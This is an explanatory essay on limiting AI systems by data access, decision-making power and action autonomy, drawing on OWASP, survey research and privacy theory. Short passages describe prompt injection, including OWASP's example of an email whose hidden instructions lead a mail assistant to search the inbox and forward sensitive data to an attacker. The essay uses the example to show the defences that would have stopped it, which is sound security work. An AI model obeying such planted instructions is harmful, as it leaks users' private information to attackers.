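# What AI systems may read, decide and do: data access, decision-making power and action autonomy as criteria for socially acceptable AI

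## Three questions about any AI system: what it may read, decide and do

Arguments about how society should limit artificial intelligence (AI) tend to center on three questions: which data a system may process (data access), how much it may decide (decision-making power), and how far it may act without a person's approval (action autonomy). These questions apply equally to chatbots, tax authorities' fraud detectors and hospital software that reads scans, and citizens can ask them without knowing how the software works.

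### Systems, agents and tools

Nobody has found a sharp line between AI and other software. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries that coordinates economic policy, began work on a definition in 2018. The OECD's *What is AI?* explains that its members chose to define an "AI system" because a system is more tangible for policy than "AI" in general. In their 2023 wording, an AI system is a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has nearly the same definition. Both definitions cover simple systems as well as complex ones, and the OECD warns that a simple system can still carry risk.

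Developers train such a system by exposing it to data and adjusting its internal numerical values, called parameters, until it performs better. In operation, the system produces outputs from new material. The EU AI Act calls the data used to fit the parameters "training data" and the data the system receives or collects for itself to produce an output "input data". A public office might forbid a supplier to train on its files but still let the finished system read one person's file to handle that person's request. Training and operation can also overlap, since some systems keep learning after their release.

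Many current products are built on a large language model (LLM), which learns from huge quantities of text to predict the next word. An LLM connected to other software can become an AI agent, a system that chooses and uses software tools over several steps to complete a task. These tools let the agent consult or affect things beyond its own text, for example by searching a database or ordering a payment.

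Definitions of "agent" vary. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) counts any compound software system that contains an AI model and takes actions within an environment. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition for the 30 products it catalogues. Each product had to work with little oversight, pursue complex goals, act directly on its surroundings and cope with vague instructions. In practice, it had to be able to make at least three tool calls without step-by-step direction and change things on a computer. Staufer and colleagues add that "choose" and "pursue" are shorthand for computation and imply no intention, a caution that also applies to "decide" and "act".

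Staufer and colleagues point out that a chatbot often does damage through a person who acts on its output, for instance by running malicious code it wrote, whereas an agent can do the damage directly. Agents also read a great deal of material from strangers, which exposes them to prompt injection, where someone plants text in that material and the system treats it as an instruction. This attack has no close equivalent in older software.

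### One assistant, three criteria

Suppose an AI assistant in a hypothetical public benefits office reads case files containing application forms, payslips, and letters from landlords and doctors. It uses them to judge whether a claimant is eligible, then pays the claimant or stops existing payments through the office's payment software. The OECD names decisions about public benefits as a setting that may raise more serious concerns than others.

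Data access concerns which sources an AI system may process, in training and in operation. For the assistant, the questions are whether it may open only the claimant's file or also a partner's bank records, and whether its supplier may train the next version on ten years of old cases.

Decision-making power is the extent to which a system's output determines what happens to someone, whether formally or in practice. For example, if the rules require a caseworker to sign every refusal of a claim, an AI assistant has no formal power to refuse anyone. But if the caseworker signs whatever the assistant recommends, its output determines the result in practice.

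Action autonomy is the extent to which a system may act without a person starting, approving or watching each action. A person may do one of these without the others. For example, a clerk may start a payment run without looking at the individual payments, or watch payments go out without being able to approve them. Autonomy can also differ between actions of the same system. An assistant might send appointment reminders unattended but need a signature before it stops anyone's payments.

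Any one of the criteria can move while the others stay where they are, as four versions of the assistant show.

| Version | What it reads | Who settles the claim | How money moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The claimant's form and payslips | A caseworker, using the assistant's summary | A clerk approves each payment or stop |
| Wider data access | The same, plus bank transactions and medical letters | A caseworker, using the assistant's summary | A clerk approves each payment or stop |
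| More decision-making power | The claimant's form and payslips | The assistant, whose finding stands | A clerk approves each payment or stop, with no authority to reopen the finding |
| More action autonomy | The claimant's form and payslips | A caseworker, using the assistant's summary | The assistant pays or stops as soon as the caseworker's decision is on file |

The last two versions are easy to confuse, and people who object to "automated benefits" may have either in mind. When the assistant decides the claim, a person still handles every payment, but no person has judged the claim. When the assistant only executes, a caseworker has judged the claim, and the remaining danger is a wrong or duplicated transaction that nobody notices for a while.

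The criteria are defined separately, but they can affect each other in practice. Suppose the assistant may freeze a payment on its own "pending review". Formally, this is only an action, and the caseworker will decide the claim next month. But the claimant cannot pay this month's rent. An assistant that can take actions affecting people on its own therefore has some decision-making power.

### Where the division comes from

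Several fields arrived at similar divisions for their own reasons. The oldest comes from research on workplace automation, well before language models. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system designers should automate, and to what extent. They saw a need for care because automation replaces some of people's work and also changes the rest. Their model has four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out an action. Designers can automate each to a different degree. A benefits office, for example, could fully automate the collection of documents and leave the later steps to staff.

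Three of the four functions clearly correspond to one criterion each. Acquiring information corresponds to data access, selecting a decision to decision-making power, and carrying out an action to action autonomy.

None of the three criteria covers analysis directly. For example, an assistant might compare a claimant's rent, payslips and sick notes and report that the claimant is probably doing undeclared work. It has opened no new source and decided nothing, so limits on data access and decision-making do not prevent this. Yet it has made an allegation that was in none of the documents. A scheme with three criteria therefore has to limit both the data that goes into an analysis and the weight given to its result.

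Acquiring information also corresponds only loosely to data access. Parasuraman and colleagues asked how to divide work between a machine and its operator. Data access raises the prior question of whether anyone should be doing that work with that data. If an office should not read a claimant's medical history, it matters little whether a clerk or a program reads it. Their model also leaves out training data, because it describes a system in operation.

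The four functions are more useful for sorting tasks than for predicting how people will behave. In an exchange with fellow researcher Kaber about the evidence for models of this kind, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that such models may not describe what operators do in complex systems, in which case the models' predictions fail to match real-life observations. We can know that a benefits assistant automates analysis and leaves the decision to a caseworker without knowing how the caseworker will use the analysis.

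A second division comes from computer security. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a list of the ten main security risks in applications that use LLMs. One is "excessive agency", which OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes as a weakness that allows damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated. This applies whatever caused the bad output, including an error by the model or a successful prompt injection.

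OWASP traces the weakness to three root causes. Excessive functionality means that the agent's tools can do more than the task needs, as when a document reader can also delete documents. Excessive permissions means that a tool has more rights on other systems than it needs, as when a tool that only has to read a database logs in with an account that can also change records. Excessive autonomy means that the application carries out high-impact actions without independent checking or approval.

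An example from the same text shows how the causes work together. A personal assistant summarises a user's incoming mail through a plugin that its developer chose and that can also send messages. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions that make the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. Any one of three changes would have prevented this: a plugin that can only read mail, a login to the mail service with read-only rights, or a rule that the user must press "send" on every draft.

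In its August 2026 edition, OWASP kept the same three causes and moved excessive agency from sixth place to third, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). The order reflects practitioners' judgement rather than a count of attacks. Prompt injection tops the list, but it would not be in the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says few clean cases reach public databases because security teams work hard to stop such attacks.

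Excessive autonomy corresponds almost exactly to the criterion of action autonomy. The other two causes each fall under two criteria, because rights to read belong to data access and rights to send, change or delete belong to action autonomy. OWASP separates these two causes by where an engineer would fix the problem, in the tool or in the account.

The larger mismatch is that OWASP's division leaves out decision-making power. An eligibility assistant with no tools, which only prints "eligible" or "not eligible", could score perfectly on functionality, permissions and autonomy. If the office follows the printout, the assistant still determines who can pay the rent. The omission is not a fault in a security checklist, which covers damaging actions by software, but it means that a system can pass a security review without the claimant's main objection being addressed.

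Part of the confusion comes from the word "autonomy", which has several definitions. The OECD uses it for the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) reviewed policy and found that regulators' definitions tend to centre on autonomy in decisions. Feng and colleagues use it for the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without involvement from its user, defined as whoever issues the request. In the benefits office, that is the caseworker. The claimant, whom the decision affects, is not a user, so the measure does not cover them. Separating decision-making power from action autonomy takes the claimant into account.

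Governments have begun to set some of these limits together. Singapore's framework for AI agents, published in January 2026, advises organisations to restrict agents' autonomy and their access to tools and data. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the announcement from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), also lists checkpoints at which a person must give approval. Because the advice is about limiting an agent's powers, it too covers reading and acting more fully than how far an output decides a person's case.

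### Being able and being allowed

The three criteria concern a system's permissions, which are what someone has authorised it to do. Permissions are separate from capabilities, the things a system is technically able to do.

A trainee caseworker may know the rules well enough to close a claim and still need a supervisor's signature. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil, 2026) bases a governance scheme for AI agents on this workplace comparison. Reviewers rate an agent on two separate scales, one for what it can do and one for what the company allows (five-level scales of this kind are common for autonomy). They rate capability first, which sets a ceiling, and then choose a level of permission at or below it based on the possible impact, who answers for mistakes, and whether an action can be undone. For example, a programmer can undo a coding agent's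 changes to a version-controlled archive by restoring the earlier version, but the effects of an agent's commands to an industrial chemical process can't be undone.

Under this scheme, a very capable system can have narrow permissions, while a weaker one may get more freedom within a tightly bounded task. In the benefits office, a simple program could send appointment reminders without supervision, while a far more capable one drafts refusals and waits for a person to approve them.

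Zheng and colleagues based the scheme on their company's review process and demonstrated it on one data-engineering agent, which they rated as highly capable but deliberately held to a lower level. This is evidence that reviewers can apply the distinction, but the demonstration did not measure whether it prevents harm.

A 2023 scheme by Morris and colleagues, summarised in the review *Defining AI Agents* (2026), ties the two more closely together, with higher levels of autonomy becoming attainable as AI grows more general and more able. Zheng and colleagues could accept this, because they also treat capability as a ceiling. The disagreement begins when people treat greater ability as sufficient reason for greater permission. Ability matters, and no office should let an assistant settle claims if it misjudges one in five. But even a very low error rate doesn't determine whether the office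 may read those bank records, who is responsible for the remaining mistakes, or whether a claimant is owed a human decision.

Common ways of measuring autonomy make it harder to distinguish from capability. *Defining AI Agents* reports that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which are standard tests of how well a system performs. A high score therefore looks like a high degree of independence. Feng and colleagues argue that an agent can do very well on such tests and still have low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. They treat autonomy as something developers choose separately from capability, and propose measuring how much user involvement an agent requires.

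Unlike a trainee who knows they must ask first, an AI system can't lose its job for ignoring the rule. Its permission may be only a sentence in its instructions, while its tools allow far more. OWASP's mail assistant had permission only to summarise emails but was able to send them, and the attacker's email exploited that difference. OWASP therefore advises developers to have the system that receives the request, such as the mail server or the payment software, check whether an action is allowed, rather than rely on the LLM to judge.

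## What "socially acceptable" means and what people say they accept

A limit on what an AI system may read, decide or do needs a justification, and public approval is an obvious candidate. Researchers have asked thousands of people in several countries which uses of AI they approve of. Their answers can support a limit only if it is clear what approval is and what follows from it.

### Acceptance, acceptability and legality

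A use of AI is accepted if people tolerate or approve of it, acceptable if it deserves approval given the reasons for and against it, and legal if current law permits it. Pollsters can measure acceptance and courts can rule on legality. Poll results and laws are among the reasons for or against a use, but no measurement or ruling can settle whether it is acceptable.

Suppose the benefits office wants its assistant to read every claimant's bank transactions to find undeclared income. Parliament passes a law that allows this, and a poll finds that 70% of adults approve. The practice is then legal and accepted, but it may still be unacceptable. Bank statements show which clinic, church or trade union a person pays, none of which affects eligibility. If a yearly income figure from the tax office would catch nearly the same errors, there is little reason for the wider search. Most of the 70% will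 also never claim a benefit, so they are approving a search of other people's accounts.

What people accept, what is justified and what is legal can differ in other ways. The office might want to learn of deaths from the civil registry, so that a widow doesn't have to report her husband's death twice. Almost everyone might welcome this, and there might be no good reason against it, but it would still be illegal if a statute forbade the two offices to share records. Or claimants might dislike an assistant that drafts letters in plain language, even though it is legal, makes fewer mistakes than the old templates and leaves every decision with the caseworker.

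Survey researchers use "acceptance" and "acceptability" loosely. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, define acceptance as citizens' agreement that using AI is appropriate for a service. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked people how acceptable they found each use and called the average "public acceptability", although an average of opinions measures acceptance rather than acceptability. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, include willingness to use, buy or try a technology in acceptance.

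A person can support developing an AI system but not want to use it, or the reverse. *Diverse Perspectives on AI* (Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues, 2025) asked 197 people whether various possible AI systems should be developed and whether they would use them. The averages imply that about 63% thought an AI telemarketer should be developed, while only about 46% would use one. For an AI elementary school teacher, about 38% favoured development and 43% would use it, so some people would apparently use a system they don't think should be developed.

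### From public approval to permission

Politicians and companies can move from a poll to a policy in one sentence. Written out, the argument has more steps:

1. Most people say that a certain use of AI is acceptable.
2. Their answers express a reasonably informed and stable judgement about that use.
3. People's judgement of a practice they live under is a strong reason to permit or forbid it.
4. No right or interest of the people affected outweighs that reason.
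5. So society should permit the use.

With "unacceptable" in place of "acceptable", the same steps lead to a ban.

A modest version of the third step is easy to defend. Horvath and colleagues point out that citizens who lack confidence in a procedure may avoid the service, disobey its decisions or deny their legitimacy. Officials therefore have a practical reason to care about acceptance even when they think the public is wrong about the technology. Public services need acceptance in order to work, but an accepted use can still be wrong.

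**Uninformed or shifting opinion.** Critics can object that survey answers don't express an informed, stable judgement. The best evidence of instability comes from Baumann and colleagues, who put the same questions to 1,514 Swiss residents in early 2022 and to 1,488 in the summer of 2023, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The questions covered seven decisions that AI might make, including loans, medical diagnoses, job interviews and the release of prisoners. Across all seven, the share of "not acceptable at all" answers rose from 24% to 30%, and the share of people who wanted only humans to decide rose from 18% to 26%. A government that had granted permissions based on the 2022 figures would have lost some of its public support within 17 months.

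One reply is that people should change their minds when the world changes, and that a public whose views stayed the same after ChatGPT arrived would inspire less trust. (The two surveys show that acceptance shifted after ChatGPT's arrival, but not that ChatGPT caused the shift.) The ranking of uses also changed less than the level of acceptance. Releasing prisoners, ending a therapy and selecting job applicants were the least accepted uses in both surveys. A regulator could reasonably rely on the ranking and revisit the level every few years.

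It isn't clear whether better information would make people more or less accepting of AI. Horvath and colleagues gave participants a short quiz on which everyday programs count as AI, and the scores made no detectable difference to how much human involvement people wanted. In Mun and colleagues' survey, frequent users of generative AI were more accepting, while people who reported more familiarity with AI ethics were less so. Both groups know something relevant, so a critic who discounts the public as uninformed has to say which kind of knowledge counts.

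**Majorities against minorities.** A poll gives no support to the fourth step, that no right or interest of the affected people outweighs general approval. Mun and colleagues found that women and others who did not identify as male were less willing to see the AI systems developed. People who reported frequent discrimination were also less willing when the system would do a professional's job, such as interviewing applicants for government support. Only 100 participants judged these professional uses, so the second finding is rough, but it concerns people with particular reason to fear a biased interviewer. In Switzerland, women's acceptance fell significantly in five of the seven scenarios and men's in only one, a difference that a national average hides.

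Some studies of acceptance do not include the people affected. Horvath and colleagues asked UK residents to choose between systems for processing work visas, although the decisions would affect foreign applicants.

Defenders of opinion research can answer that opinions need not all count equally. Pollsters can question claimants separately from taxpayers, and constitutions already put some matters beyond any majority's reach. This answer is sound, but it abandons the simple argument that majority acceptance is enough, because rights that limit the majority need a separate justification. Leaving the decision to the people directly affected would not work either, since claimants would benefit from a lenient system and the people who fund the benefits also have an interest in the outcome.

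People may also say yes because they see no way to refuse, and their resignation can be mistaken for consent. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz et al., 2026) cites earlier research on chatbot users who disclosed sensitive information while misunderstanding what happens to it, and who resigned themselves to this in exchange for a useful tool. Workload can have a similar effect. *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird et al., 2026) examines how much independence software developers at Microsoft would give AI tools. Developers who found a task more demanding were more willing to let the tool proceed without their approval, and one who loved coding explained that there was too much of it to do.

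It is harder to tell whether people approve of a use of AI or are just used to it. Of the 100 uses in Eriksson and colleagues' survey, people reported some of the most experience with AI that handles customer service without human involvement, which is chosen by companies rather than callers. Across organisational uses, people with more experience of a use tended to accept it more. They may have become resigned to it, or they may equally have learned that it works. The researchers found some support for the second explanation, since perceptions such as greater benefit and lower risk accounted for about 44% of the link between experience and acceptance, but over half of the link remains unexplained.

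The reply to the resignation objection is to count approval only where people could easily have refused. Someone who lets an app book their flights can stop tomorrow, so their continued use is some evidence that they approve. A benefits claimant with a rent problem can't go to a different benefits office. The argument from approval to permission is therefore stronger for tools that people choose for themselves than for systems that the state or an employer applies to them.

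### Accuracy, appeals and the human share of a decision

Horvath and colleagues ran an experiment in December 2019 that remains useful because it varied human involvement and data sharing together. They showed 2,143 people in the UK pairs of imaginary systems for handling permit applications and asked which system they preferred in each pair. Everyone compared systems for work visas. Half then compared systems for parking permits that a council grants by location, where officials have little discretion, while the other half compared systems for parking permits that depend on need and caring duties, where officials have a great deal of discretion. The researchers assigned the systems' features at random, so they could estimate how much each feature changed the chance that people would choose a system.

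| Change in the system | Work visa | Parking, by location | Parking, by need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm is right 99% of the time, not 80% | +18 points | +15 | +11 |
| Each application costs £100, not £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| Applicants cannot appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| Office neither keeps nor shares personal data | not included | +7 | +8 |
| Office gives no information about the algorithm | −3 | −5 | −3 |
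| Human makes 75% of the decision, not none of it | +4 | +3 | +1 |

Human involvement had a small effect, which in the parking tasks was statistically significant only by a looser standard than usual. Where officials had wide discretion, people preferred a human share of 25% to a larger one, perhaps because they distrusted the officials too. A larger human share generally did not make up for a system's other faults, such as low accuracy or the lack of an appeal. The University of Exeter's press release, *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness*, takes its title from one of the weakest effects. In it, Horvath draws the better conclusion that citizens want technology that works and will forgo heavy human supervision if they get it.

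Two features of the design qualify this result. The effect of human involvement may have been smaller because it's hard to picture an official making 25% of a decision. Appeals also concern decision-making power, since an appeal stops the system's output from being final. People cared more about the chance to contest a result than about data sharing or how much of the result a human had produced. In the benefits office, a working appeal may therefore reassure claimants more than a caseworker's signature on every refusal.

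The participants also had to choose one system from each pair, and every system used AI, so we can tell which kind they preferred but not whether they wanted an AI system at all.

Baumann and colleagues later gave people more options, with four arrangements to choose from. In 2023, 41% wanted a human to decide with advice from AI, 26% wanted AI to decide while a human checked and could intervene, 26% wanted no AI involved, and 7% would let AI decide alone. Two thirds favoured some mixture of human and AI, but the two mixtures give the human very different amounts of power. For decisions like releasing a prisoner, about 40% wanted humans only.

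### A wider map of uses

Horvath and colleagues tested two kinds of permit, while Eriksson and colleagues covered 100 applications. The 589 Americans in Eriksson's study, a sample representative by sex, age and political affiliation, each rated 12 of the applications on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), so roughly 70 people rated each one. Participants also ticked which of five moral qualities applied to each application: that it is risky, creates benefit, is dishonest, is unnatural or reduces accountability.

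These five qualities predicted 91.4% of the variation between the applications' average ratings. Risk and benefit alone predicted 69.6%, so people consider more than those two. But the 91.4% applies to averages, and differences between applications accounted for only 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings. Participants also ticked the qualities shortly before giving their verdicts, so some may have made their answers consistent. When the researchers removed that possibility by averaging the perceptions of people who accepted a use with those of people who rejected it, the qualities still predicted 46.6%.

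AI that determines eligibility for government benefits scored 3.59, a little below the neutral 4. About half the raters thought it beneficial and about half thought it risky, but 60% said it reduced accountability. For AI that decides asylum cases, which scored 2.42, 72% said the same. Reduced accountability counted against uses by organisations but had no clear effect on personal uses, which makes sense because people don't have to justify their personal tasks to strangers.

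Many of the applications in Eriksson and colleagues' study fall mainly under data access, decision-making power or action autonomy, although the researchers did not sort them this way.

| Criterion most at stake | Applications, with average rating out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Data access | Monitoring employees' productivity (4.56); watching public spaces for crime (4.35); tracking all of a user's actions to give better help (4.00); watching public spaces for breaches of social norms (3.42) |
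| Decision-making power | Issuing traffic tickets and minor penalties (3.70); determining eligibility for benefits (3.59); hiring without human review (2.73); deciding asylum cases (2.42); sentencing criminals without human review (1.85) |
| Action autonomy | Replying to social invitations (4.43); managing salary payments (4.22); driving a car with nobody on board (3.43); flying passenger planes without pilots (1.94); performing surgery with no doctor present (1.90) |

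Ratings were near the middle of the scale for uses that mainly involve watching people, and below the middle for all uses in which AI decides about a person. Uses in which AI acts alone ranged from mild approval to strong rejection, depending on how serious a mistake would be, from an awkward reply to a plane crash. The comparison is rough because the uses differ in their stakes as well as in the criterion they illustrate, and few of the 100 applications involve reading someone's data without also making a decision or taking an action.

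### Handing over one's own tasks

Surveys about AI agents mostly ask what people would delegate on their own behalf. Between April and July 2026, Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. Each participant rated how much of the task AI should do, from none (0) to all of it (4), in nine of 45 scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life. Travel had the highest average rating, 2.40, and mental health and emotional support had the lowest, 1.51. Participants gave AI the entire task in 15% of answers and none of it in 16%.

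People worried most about privacy in mental health and personal finance, but once the researchers held other factors constant, privacy concern had no detectable link to how much people would delegate. Trust in the agent had by far the strongest link. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with almost half a point more delegation. People who wanted AI to take the lead, had used AI for the same task before or expected to save money also delegated more. Those who feared that automation would make life less fulfilling delegated less.

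People may still mind who sees their data despite this result. Some of those who worry about privacy presumably trust the agent less because of it, and a model that holds trust constant leaves out this indirect effect. Wheeler and colleagues also measured how worried people felt, but didn't offer them a choice between an agent that shares data and one that doesn't. Horvath and colleagues did offer such a choice, and the difference moved preferences by 7 or 8 points. People can prefer a system that doesn't share their data when everything else is equal, and still delegate despite general worry about privacy.

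Wheeler and colleagues asked only people who wanted at least some automation to describe in their own words how the AI should work. Of 2,156 usable answers, 66% described AI assisting people or working alongside them, 48% described it carrying out the task, and 26% described both. The researchers conclude that people want "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work and a person keeps the important decisions. Some participants said this, such as one who wanted the AI to find appointments but not confirm them without approval. However, only 8.8% of the answers explicitly kept a right to review, approve or overrule. The other participants may have taken that right for granted or not cared about it, and we can't tell which from their answers.

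To find where people stop accepting a larger role for AI, Choudhuri and colleagues analysed 1,535 written answers from 448 Microsoft developers about where they did and did not want AI in their work. They placed each answer on a five-level scale and treated two steps on it as the most important. At the action boundary, AI moves from advising to producing the work, which takes effect only when the developer approves it. At the decision-making boundary, AI goes ahead unless the developer stops it.

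In 74% of answers, developers did not let AI make decisions without their approval. Another 16% accepted full automation, and 10% kept only a veto. Developers wanted the most control over design, planning, mentoring and communication, and the least over testing and security checks.

Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work at all. Different factors affected whether they would make their own approval optional. Those who identified with a task were less willing to do so, and those facing heavy demands were more willing. The effects were modest. A typical increase in felt accountability lowered the odds of letting AI produce the work by 18%, and stable differences between individual developers explained far more. Three language models sorted the answers into levels by majority vote, and two researchers who recoded a sample agreed closely with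 them.

Despite its name, the decision-making boundary mostly concerns action autonomy, since no outsider's benefits claim or court sentence depends on a developer's approval. A similar study in the benefits office would cover caseworkers but not claimants, who might accept different limits.

### Which criterion moves opinion most

Decision-making power probably affects whether people accept an AI system when the decision concerns another person and the stakes are high. People give AI judges and asylum officers low ratings and value being able to appeal, and few would let AI decide alone. Data access has a smaller effect, but a consistent one where researchers varied it directly. The effect of action autonomy is the hardest to assess, since opinion ranges from indifference to alarm depending on the action, and most questions about it concern people's own chores or jobs.

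I would not put much weight on the exact order. None of these researchers varied all three criteria in one experiment, and accuracy, cost and the seriousness of a mistake often mattered more than any of the three. Inaccurate systems were unpopular even with a human in charge.

People's opinions about who should set the limits on AI are separate from their opinions about particular uses. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. Participants compared pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals that differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or technology companies, and worked nationally or internationally. They chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often. They also preferred governments to companies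 and international to national rules, but these preferences were about a quarter as large.

Preferences differed between countries and social groups. In China the preference for safety was too weak to be statistically significant. Brazilian respondents slightly preferred self-regulation by companies, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. People with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs had a weaker preference for safety than other respondents, which matters if people like them write the rules.

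Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that current regulation, especially in the US, is out of step with what citizens want. Their results show a broad wish for regulation, since even the less popular options scored above the midpoint when people rated them individually. The results are weaker evidence about whether actual policies match what people want. Their proposals put safety first without stating a price, and in the parking experiment a system lost 18 points when its price was higher. People might still choose safety if it made products more expensive or delayed them, but the researchers did not ask about this.

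### Do people act as they say?

None of these studies tracked what people later did with a system they had accepted or rejected. Eriksson and colleagues say the link between moral judgement and adoption needs further research. They found that the uses people had most experience with were also the most accepted, with strong correlations of about 0.7. But a single survey can't show whether approval led to use or the reverse.

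Wheeler and colleagues asked people what they would pay, which should be a somewhat harder test than a rating. The typical answer was a one-off $10 for an automated task, but 29% of answers were zero and one was $200,000. The payments were hypothetical, which makes it easy to name a high sum, and the researchers warn that preferences may change once people experience real errors and benefits.

Even if we could observe people's behaviour, it might not reveal what they accept. By the summer of 2023, 45% of the Swiss respondents had tried ChatGPT, and 15% used it regularly. Over the same period, acceptance of AI in decisions about loans, patients and prisoners had gone down. People can ask a chatbot for a recipe and still refuse to let an algorithm decide who leaves prison, so a company's user numbers are evidence of public consent only to the uses people have chosen.

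## Which data an AI system may use

Someone who posts a holiday photo or emails a doctor chooses to share information, usually with particular people and for a particular reason. AI developers and users can use the same information for very different purposes, sometimes years later. Limits on data access therefore have to cover who may use the data now and for what purpose, as well as whether the person once agreed to share it.

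### Building a model and running one

Suppose a benefits office's archive contains a claimant's letter about her depression. If the supplier trains a model on the archive, the letter is one of several hundred thousand documents and changes the model's parameters very slightly. No one at the supplier has to read it. But if the finished assistant opens the letter while handling her claim, the letter can affect whether she gets her rent money that week.

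The main privacy risk in training is that the model retains personal information. Carlini and colleagues, in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), prompted GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and recovered hundreds of passages it had memorised word for word, some with people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. Such passages are difficult to remove. According to ilSoftware.it's *GDPR, l'UE apre all'AI senza consenso* (2026), an administrator can find and delete a record in a database, but a training document affects numerical values throughout the model and leaves no separate entry to delete. A filter may stop the model from repeating a passage, but the information can remain in the model's parameters.

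The best remedies therefore come before training. The office can withhold the archive from the supplier, or hand over only documents with names and medical details removed. After training, the only sure remedy is to train the model again without the letter, which is expensive.

Mistakes in operation are easier to correct. An administrator can withdraw the assistant's access, delete its logs and reopen the claim. But the harm comes sooner and falls on one identifiable person, such as when the assistant copies a line from that person's letter into a reply to their landlord.

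Data that an AI system processes in use can later become training data, because a working assistant builds up a record of questions and files that its supplier may want for training the next version. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. According to legal scholars writing on the European Law Blog (2026), the board's Opinion 28/2024 asked regulators to distinguish the risks to people whose data went into a model from the risks to people whose data the model processes in use.

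### Kinds of source

Public web pages are the easiest data to collect, and developers have trained language models on billions of them. Website owners can publish a file asking automated collectors to stay away, but collectors can ignore it. A public page may also contain legally protected personal data, often about someone who didn't write it, such as a witness in a local news report. When an AI agent reads a page during a task, the privacy risk is usually smaller, and the main risk is prompt injection, in which text on the page manipulates what the agent does.

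Using copyrighted works to train AI can affect whether authors keep control of their work and earn money from it. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets developers analyse works they can lawfully access unless the owner has reserved the right, which for online works requires a notice that software can read. An author who does nothing therefore gives permission. American courts apply the more open-ended doctrine of fair use. In June 2025 a federal judge, William Alsup, ruled that Anthropic could train its models on books it had bought, but that its library of pirated copies was not fair use. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

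Memorisation matters for copyright too. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed German songwriters' rights because its models had memorised their lyrics and could reproduce them. What a deployed system does with copyrighted text is a separate question. Summarising an article for a paying subscriber is different from giving the whole article to people who haven't paid.

Personal data is any information about an identifiable person, and some of it can expose that person to discrimination or shame. The setting matters as much as the content, particularly where people can't easily go elsewhere. Pupils and benefits claimants are in this position, so a pupil's use of the school's software is little evidence of consent. In *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), the European Trade Union Committee for Education, which represents teachers' unions, objected to a draft EU rule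 that it feared would let large technology companies train AI on the data of students and educators.

Employees are in a similar position with workplace records. A well-known example is the email of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The federal energy regulator published the messages, in which staff wrote to colleagues about deals, lunches and divorces, during its investigation. A version with about 500,000 messages became a standard research collection and later went into a public dataset for training language models. The regulator had a good reason to publish evidence of market manipulation, but that reason doesn't justify publishing personal messages or training language models on the emails.

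A user can agree to let an AI system read their mail, files and screen, but other people wrote much of what is in a mailbox. Microsoft's Recall feature, announced in 2024, saves pictures of a Windows user's screen every few seconds so that the user can search them later. After security researchers objected, Microsoft delayed the release and made the feature opt-in. Only the user opts in, although the pictures can also include other people's messages.

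### Contextual integrity

In each of these cases, the objection is that information has left the setting it came from. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed this idea into a theory of privacy called contextual integrity, in the paper *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and the book *Privacy in Context* (2010). On her account, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting in which people shared the information, regardless of whether the information is secret or public.

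To describe a flow of information, we have to specify whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and on what terms it passes, such as confidentiality, consent or a legal duty. For example, a patient tells her doctor that she drinks too much. The doctor may tell a liver specialist who is treating her, but not her employer. The two disclosures differ only in the recipient and the terms.

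A data flow that breaks an established norm is suspect but not necessarily wrong. Nissenbaum asks who gains and who loses from it, and whether it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old practice did. By that test, the civil registry may tell the benefits office about deaths, because this serves the purpose of both offices.

Old social media posts are harder to judge. A woman might have joined a public forum for people with panic attacks in 2012 and described her own attacks there. Her readers would have been other members and anyone who happened to search for the subject. A developer who copies the forum for training changes who receives her posts and on what terms, so the data flow is suspect.

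The developer can reply that no employee will read her post, that its effect on the model is tiny, and that the resulting chatbot may help other people with panic attacks, as the forum was meant to. This defence is fair if the developer removes names and checks for memorised text, but much weaker if the developer wants the posts for targeting advertising at anxious people. A developer using a post about fixing a printer would barely need it. Public posts therefore vary too much for one rule to cover them all.

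A developer might also argue that training on posts breaks no norm because none against it existed in 2012, when almost nobody had thought of it. Under Nissenbaum's approach, those who defend a new practice must show that it is at least as good as the information flows people were used to. Critics can object that this favours the status quo, since early search engines would have faced the same requirement.

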